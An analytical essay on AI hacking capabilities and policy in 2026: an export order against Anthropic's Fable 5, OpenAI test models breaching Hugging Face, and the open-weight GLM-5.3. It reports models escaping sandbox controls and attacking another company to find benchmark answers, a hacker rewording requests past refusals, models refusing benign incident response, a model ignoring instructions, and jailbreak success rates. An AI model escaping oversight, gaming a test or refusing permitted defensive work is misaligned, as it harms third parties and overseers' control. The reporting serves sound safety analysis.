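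The 2025 espionage campaign was already evidence against Saxe's further premise that attackers avoid closely monitored models. Uren (2026) describes another counterexample in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A hacker in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS, the research group that studied the case, obtained the hacker's working files, which included a résumé with a full name. The hacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out which services were exposed, wrote exploits and collected the data.

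Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, insisted that the work was authorised, and carried on. So at least one careless attacker relied on closed models and met very little resistance. These older models lacked Fable's filters, and one case can't show how common such attackers are. But it shows that monitoring can miss a long series of crimes.

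Uren still reaches a conclusion close to Saxe's. The hacker could have done the same work with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6. Uren thinks governments should focus on better security because keeping capable models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

That week the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a joint warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agencies expected models specialised for cyberattacks within months and called for a response from the whole of society. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve such abilities for well-meaning users. The warning also fit poorly with the export order, which then barred citizens of the other four countries from using two of the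 strongest tools for finding flaws.

Saxe compares the order to the encryption disputes of the 1990s and to later alarms about hacking tools such as Metasploit, and thinks the case for openness won each time because it was right. Saxe accepts that locking down a model may one day make sense, if the evidence supports it. The evidence for this order was so thin that one can reject the order without accepting all of Saxe's premises. A spy who was refused Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7 to get the help that had been demonstrated, and Chinese developers released another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, while Fable 5 was off the market.

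### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access until July 1. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days earlier. Businesses had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might call one of the two models, including software set to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. They also had to find out which employees were foreign nationals, and to check contracts and data rules before switching models.

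The approved American organisations had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government when the order ended. The effect on open-source repairs was probably small, because maintainers already had a long backlog of reports.

Nobody has published a figure for lost sales. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a Weiss Ratings investor newsletter, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, the company takes in about $3.2 billion in 18 days. The sales it lost directly during the shutdown must have been well below this, because its other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had barely started to earn money.

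Customers who left for good could cost Anthropic more. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the documents for its planned stock-market listing. But that quarter began after the order had ended, and growth that fast can slow for many reasons. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks because they might happen, so the warning is not evidence that customers left.

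Investors' losses were also mostly hypothetical. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modeled Anthropic's finances during the shutdown and again afterwards. In its pessimistic scenario, the order had delayed the listing to April 2028 and lowered the company's value to about $627 billion. After the withdrawal, the listing date in that scenario returned to 2027 and the value rose to about $720 billion. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one firm's forecasts, but they suggest that the order mainly increased the risk of a very bad outcome, and that at least half of this damage disappeared after the withdrawal.

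Fortune thought that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries, though it saw no real European alternative. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies win foreign markets. The Japanese company Sakana AI promoted Fugu, a system that coordinates several AI agents, and said it matched Fable and Mythos. The R Street Institute describes Fugu as designed to operate around export controls. Sakana's promotion shows that a seller expected demand, but there is no public count of customers who switched because of the order.

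European politicians reacted quickly. Some lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed AI of its own, Sobhan reports. Europeans had been saying this for years, and calling for European AI is much easier than building it. But the order made their argument harder to answer, because Americans selling AI to European ministries could no longer say that Washington would never cut off an ally overnight.

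### Government review since June

The administration next asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models. When OpenAI announced them on June 26, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE.

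The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The request therefore delayed the model by about 12 days. The delay disrupted most users less than the order against Fable 5 did, since nobody lost a model they had already built into their work. The episode also suggests that a request might have been enough in Anthropic's case. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that the government considered dangerous, so its consent doesn't prove that the scheme was voluntary.

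Critics on both sides of American politics objected to the government's approach. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, argued that the executive order had made approval mandatory in practice, whatever its text said. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. He thought officials had dismissed the risks for too long and so had never hired the experts they now needed.

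Written rules could have answered some of these complaints. The White House announced that it had finished its framework by the August 1 deadline, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. After officials met large technology companies on August 4, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan would not cover these models. The exemption would spare small developers some trouble, but it would also give the government less chance to examine models that nobody can recall once they are released.

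In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had already read it, while most open-source developers had not. A start-up can't prepare for a review under rules it isn't allowed to see, and it has no staff in Washington who could learn them informally.

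The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain's AISI published tests of OpenAI's newest models on December 1, so the framework has not ended such sharing, though it may limit it.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts there that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided that they disclose the restriction and courts can review it. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, Commerce could still have stopped Fable 5 on June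 12, but it would have had to explain the problem, and someone could then have tried the same prompts on Haiku 4.5 that weekend.

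## The Hugging Face breach and the choice of model for defence

Ten days after Fable 5 came back on the market, AI models built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally, and they broke in to look for the test's answers, though nobody had told them to. When Hugging Face's security team asked American models to help investigate, the models refused, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

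### The breach

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the breach. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the administration had just cleared for general sale, also took part. OpenAI was running both on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploitation tasks, with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of those tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The models that got stuck on them bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, shared their discoveries with one another and searched other companies' systems for solutions, though breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. One model's reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the model carried on.

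This behaviour had started during training in May and June, when OpenAI's models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what it meant. They repaired the damage, and the tests resumed.

The models got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and spread over the weekend. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Even so, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that they did in hours what would take a skilled human weeks.

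Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that its models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI (2026), the models also used four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

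Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. The response could have been faster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had already told the police but did not know who was responsible. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on their own network, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced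 its role on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Joshua Saxe, the security researcher who opposed the export order, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic, Meta, AISI and the testing company Irregular had all had similar incidents in the past year or so, but gave no details. OpenAI and Hugging Face attribute this breach to OpenAI's models alone.

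### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

To find out what the intruder had touched, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 logged events full of real attack commands and malicious code. It first sent them to leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models at first. According to noze, it identified them in a later timeline as Claude Opus and Fable, and complained that they treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

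The closed models were available but refused to help. Anthropic classes analysing logs and responding to a break-in as benign, so the refusals were mistakes by its own standard. They came two weeks after Fable 5 had returned with an extra classifier and a wide safety margin. Opus, the usual fallback for requests that Fable blocks, did not help either.

The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, decode the malicious code, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. The logs contained working credentials, which never had to leave the company's systems. Hugging Face described this as a second benefit, after explaining that the closed models had refused.

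Hugging Face says only that it used GLM-5.2 for the forensic analysis of the breach, and it has not named the models in its monitoring system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) gave GLM-5.2 too much credit by reporting that the company used it to detect the breach. The model helped Hugging Face understand the attack, but there is no good evidence that the model stopped it.

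### Does defence need open models?

In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Forlini. He argued that attackers ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. Delangue's business depends on open models, but many people without that interest also thought the refusals were a serious problem. SANS, a security training organisation, expected the refusals to be the first part of the story that security chiefs would recognise. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models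 handle without issue".

The export order strengthens Delangue's argument. If the break-in had happened three weeks earlier, Hugging Face could not have used Fable 5 at all, even for work that the model's filters allowed. A copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines keeps working whatever Z.ai or a government decides.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, disagreed with Delangue's claim that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. He called it overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities as open models. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, so the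 compliance that helped Hugging Face would help a criminal just as much.

Papadatos is right that one case can't support a claim about millions of attacks. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and engineers who know how to run a large model. In a comment below its disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller companies without such machines were defenceless. Another replied that four small Nvidia computers would be enough. Even if that is true, a hospital would need someone who could set them up and interpret the results.

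But how quickly attackers adapt matters less for the work Hugging Face did, because the logs of a finished attack don't change. The investigators only needed a model that would read the logs and could understand the exploits in them. An open model that could do this but had little skill at writing exploits would have suited both Delangue and Papadatos. However, it would be difficult to build, and users could try to train the missing skill back in.

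### If Hugging Face had held trusted access

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the breach. Earlier membership would probably have prevented the refusals, because the scheme already let verified defenders obtain working exploits for known flaws, which is riskier than letting them analyse the logs of an attack. Hugging Face was well known and, according to The Stack, had reached $100 million in annual revenue, so it should have had little trouble qualifying. Getting access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have been harder, because Anthropic was not yet taking applications.

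Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that defenders under attack need strong models within hours or even minutes, and can't wait to be vetted by a supplier. That is a good argument against making people apply during an emergency, but a weaker one against trusted access in general, because companies can apply in advance, just as they can install an open model beforehand. Hugging Face managed without much preparation because running models is its business, but most companies would find it easier to fill in an application than to run GLM-5.2.

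Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs, including live credentials, to a supplier that might have kept a record of them. The supplier in this case, OpenAI, was also the source of the attack, though neither company knew it. Sending the logs might have helped, since OpenAI's staff could have recognised their own test a few days sooner. Still, a company that has just been broken into has good reason not to send the evidence to outsiders before it knows who did it.

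### If GLM-5.2 had not existed

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, less than four weeks before the attack, but Hugging Face had other options. AISI estimated that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by a similar margin. Kimi K2.7 was also available and had already matched Fable 5 at finding the flaws in the Amazon report. Reading logs is easier than discovering zero-days, so one of these models would probably have been good enough, though perhaps slower.

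Without a capable open model, Hugging Face would have had to do much more of the work by hand, which it estimated would have taken days. Meanwhile, it could have revoked every credential that might have leaked, and it did begin replacing passwords and keys broadly as a precaution. Since it had cut off the intruder by July 13, the main harm would probably have been a longer disruption and more time without knowing what the intruder had taken.

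The case therefore supports keeping capable open models available, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly developers should publish the newest ones. If Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 three months later, Hugging Face would probably have lost some time. It would have lost much more under a rule that took every capable open model away from defenders, unless closed models stopped refusing this kind of work.

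### Models that nobody has released

Others thought the argument over GLM-5.2 missed the main danger. The model that led the attack had no customers, so identity checks and filters on public products couldn't have contained it. The June executive order also ties the government's early look at new models to their release, and OpenAI didn't intend to release this one.

The delayed release of GPT-5.6 Sol left a related gap, because it controlled who could buy the model but not what OpenAI did with it. At the government's request, OpenAI held back general release until the administration approved it on July 8. That same day, models inside OpenAI regained the internet access that they would use to attack Hugging Face.

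Nathan Lambert, the supporter of open models who had answered the fears about Mythos, concluded that the leading developers were not watching their models closely enough. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) proposes more openness, including open models close to the frontier that outsiders can study. This would help researchers understand how such behaviour arises, but it wouldn't have revealed to anyone outside OpenAI that an unreleased prototype was attacking a company that weekend.

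Security hawks can reasonably reply that release limits were never meant to stop this kind of accident. Saxe points out that a well-meaning developer losing control of a model is a different threat from a criminal using one on purpose. The breach also shows what a criminal could do with such a model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A gang could then download one and use it deliberately, for more than the test answers sought in this breach.

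The measures that might have prevented the breach were within OpenAI's control. The company already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a new test based on the incident, giving a model the standard ChatGPT instructions and software made it over a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Saxe thinks well-known security practices would have been enough to stop the escape.

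OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. These measures slow OpenAI's research, but they don't take any tools away from defenders.

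These precautions depend on OpenAI keeping to them. Lambert doubts that the company will stay cautious, because it is under pressure to increase its revenue. Saxe expects customers to demand some safety, because nobody wants to buy a coding assistant that occasionally hacks another company. Although he wanted Mythos and GPT-5.6 released faster, he thinks that "we probably need some kind of regulation" for the safety measures that customers won't pay for.

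## GLM-5.3, a comparable model that anyone can download

Four weeks after Hugging Face described how GLM-5.2 had helped it investigate the OpenAI breach, the model's developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), announced GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking. Z.ai planned to publish the new model's weights, as it had with GLM-5.2 in June. But on August 14 it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold the weights back for about two weeks.

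Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it expected other developers to catch up and feared that some would be careless. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview. It nearly matches that model on some tests, but on others it is more than half a year behind the best closed models.

### Why Z.ai waited, and for how long

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. As the company scaled up post-training, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

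Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended the jump in the model's ability to write exploits. Training the model to find flaws seems to have also made it better at exploiting them, which is bad news for anyone hoping for an open model that can do only the first.

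The delay applied only to the weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service from the start. It cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Mythos 5. Z.ai initially reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for selected partners and verified users under a trusted-access programme, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

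Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is included in the weights people download. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's computers, and anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

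The company published the weights on August 25, three days ahead of its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Eleven days is very little time for repairs. At the rate open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws Anthropic reported to them, they would have fixed about 36.

The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Once a company has accepted that a model can be too dangerous to release immediately, it will find it harder to deny this about a stronger one.

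### The licence and the "open shield"

The licence lets people use, modify and sell the model with almost no conditions. One clause requires companies that offer the model as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months, to pass a security review before using it commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The clause might make a large cloud company more careful about its customers, but it wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy, who would ignore a licence anyway.

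A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came with a standard MIT licence, which has no such clause. By September 2, people had downloaded it about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times. noze reports that volunteers had made compressed copies of the full model that need less hardware.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, arguing that an open world also needs "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and published a list of the flaws its models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and Axios reports that more than 1,000 of these are high or critical severity. The offer will help projects that have time to act on the results, but it will mainly add to the backlog of maintainers who had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

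### What Z.ai's own scores measure

The most quoted result was that GLM-5.3 had beaten every closed model on CyberGym, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model gets source code with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. This is a useful skill, but it doesn't require finding an unknown flaw. An August article by noze points out that a crash is still a long way from a new vulnerability. When CyberGym's developers looked for unknown flaws, people checked the 759 resulting crashes and confirmed 9 zero-days.

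The lead over Mythos 5 is about ten tasks in a single run, too few to show that either model is better. CyberGym scores also barely separate strong models from weaker ones now. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, although both are far behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, separates them much better. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches. The early ones include running the faulty code and crashing the program, later ones include reading and writing memory at will, and the last is running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

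A third test, ExploitGym, gives no credit for partial progress. Z.ai ran the model on 869 tasks with two time limits.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, "two hours" | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
| ExploitGym, "six hours" | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

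Z.ai's model card labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", the public model whose filters redirect risky requests to Opus 4.8, but eWeek and other outlets identify it as Mythos 5. The scores on the two exploit tests fit Mythos 5 much better. Fable 5's filters blocked exploit writing, and Opus 4.8 scored only 38.1% when CAISI ran ExploitBench, so a filtered Fable could hardly have reached 78%.

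Z.ai also seems to have taken the American models' ExploitGym scores from elsewhere, since its notes list only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as tested. It calculated the hours in the table from each model's usual speed of producing text instead of measuring them, so comparisons with other laboratories' two-hour results are rough. To its credit, the company published all of this, so other people can repeat the tests or dispute them.

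### What government testers found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, a month before GLM-5.3. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, and roughly equal to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

Some early reports on GLM-5.2 were far more alarming. SecureWorld's *Alert* cited tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos at detecting targeted vulnerabilities. Both results can be right, because Semgrep tested detection and CAISI tested exploitation.

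The 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 in August is about three points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. The two organisations ran the test differently, and Z.ai's method seems slightly more generous, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in Z.ai's test than in CAISI's. Even so, by this measure an open-weight model had nearly matched the model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell in April, though not the one it released in June.

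However, partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model can reach many of the early milestones without completing an attack. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, but it never got V8 to run its own code in the joint British and American assessment in July.

CAISI tested GLM-5.3 too and reported on September 17 that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the jump that Z.ai had reported. It said on October 30 that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

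### How far behind are open models?

The British estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months predates GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached it by matching each open model with the earlier closed model it resembled and counting the months between their releases.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer one comes from The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

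GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2, so its success rate per attempt can understate how dangerous it is.

Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is near the top of the British range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. That would put it level with the models of about February and behind Mythos Preview. But Z.ai published the weights only four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with that model on ExploitBench.

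The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3's abilities are uneven. An overall index measures ability across many tasks, while Z.ai's training seems to have helped most with exploits. Results from Irregular, the testing company that had also assessed GPT-5.5, fit this explanation. Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose its own route, recover from failures and use the results of each step in the next. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

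In those three, it moved from one application into internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract data. It refused none of the tasks. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. This suggests the lag is longer for whole attacks than for single exploits. Succeeding "at least once" is a lenient standard, but it might be enough for an attacker who can retry for a few dollars.

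Irregular found another reason to distrust scores for finding flaws. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorized during training played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by detecting what has changed. This doesn't work on a real flaw that was always there, because the memorized version contains it too.

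Closed models do the same, so this gives GLM-5.3 no special advantage. But when Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. A hospital that wants to use GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses in its own network should worry at least as much about the model ignoring instructions as about its score.

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's study, published on September 29, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that models as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld "have now arrived".

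They then tested how well GLM-5.3 refused to help attackers. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which apparently recognised criminal language better than criminal work. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even with public jailbreaks, but never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits step by step.

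Anthropic stands to benefit from these findings. It sells closed models that compete with a free one, its main selling point against Z.ai is safety, and it wants mandatory testing for both open and closed models. It also chose the attacks. AISI's specialists had needed only hours to get a limited jailbreak of Fable 5, so "did not succeed" applies to simple techniques, not to attacks by experts. But the central result on exploits doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because Z.ai's own ExploitBench score points the same way.

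Z.ai has the opposite interest. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, but by mid-July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, according to CAISI. That valuation depends on Z.ai being seen as a serious rival to the American developers. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release for two weeks also advertises it, as critics had said of Anthropic in April. The announcement doesn't seem to have impressed investors, since KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% that day.

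The bypass rates matter less for GLM-5.3 than they would for a closed model. A jailbreak is an attacker's only way around a closed model's refusals, but someone with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can train the refusals away. Better refusals would mostly stop people who can write a prompt but can't modify a model or find a modified copy to download. Improving refusals is still worthwhile, because there are many more of these people than people who can do either.

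### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI went beyond benchmarks and tried to attack a complete, current browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe using GLM-5.3 to target the patch gap in Firefox. For each new version, the model had up to 48 hours and access to everything public on the day of release, including published fixes that would not ship until the next version.

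It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to load the page. The same method could have stolen saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and compromising each version cost about $1,000 in computing.

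Unlike Mythos Preview in the earlier experiment by Xiao and colleagues, GLM-5.3 had to get past the full browser's protections. In one attempt, it used a pending fix to gain control of memory inside the browser but still could not read the file. It then diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed, and added more stages until the page worked.

The six successes were not independent, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a waiting fix with the same second flaw, which was not public. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, so an attacker would now have to find a replacement. Epoch also spent more than $100,000 before the method became cheap, partly on building a realistic offline environment. A gang would have to pay for some of that work too, but only once.

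A real attacker would also have had to reach victims by sending out links, buying advertisements or breaking into a popular website. They would then have had to collect the stolen data before the next update, without being noticed by Mozilla or the companies that maintain lists of malicious pages. Stolen cookies are worth little until somebody uses them to empty an account. Criminals already know how to do all this and can buy much of it from one another, whereas the part GLM-5.3 supplied used to require rare expertise.

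Similar attempts on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about another $100,000 on them. The model did very well on ExploitBench, which is made entirely of Chrome flaws, but that benchmark tests only V8 and gives the model the relevant fix. The real browser has further layers around V8. Ament and colleagues warn that a better prompt or a stronger open model might succeed.

No company that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch refused a request or raised an alarm, even where it could have watched what the model was doing. That includes Z.ai, which had promised this kind of monitoring in August. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

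The experiment also exposes a weakness in the plan to give defenders a head start. Attackers can use each fix from Glasswing or Daybreak to learn where a flaw was, and anyone can now have a model read those fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and get them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly, but a week is several times longer than the model needed. Most open-source projects will take longer still because they have fewer people and no automatic updates.

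### A release that nobody can undo

Security hawks oppose publishing a model like this because the developer could not undo a mistake. According to AISI, once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to improve safeguards after a failure, ban users or withdraw the model. The June order showed that a mistake with Fable 5 could be corrected in an afternoon, if clumsily, which would not be possible with GLM-5.3.

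This is true even if closed models are insecure. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reports, but the developers of those models can fix them. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and Brockman was writing less than a month after OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

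Saxe, who had opposed the order against Fable 5, was also worried about private copies. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision. When a gang runs its own copy of a model, no developer can see the gang's requests. This fits Saxe's view that attackers avoid monitored models. It also means that someone can favour wide access to closed models without favouring wide access to open weights.

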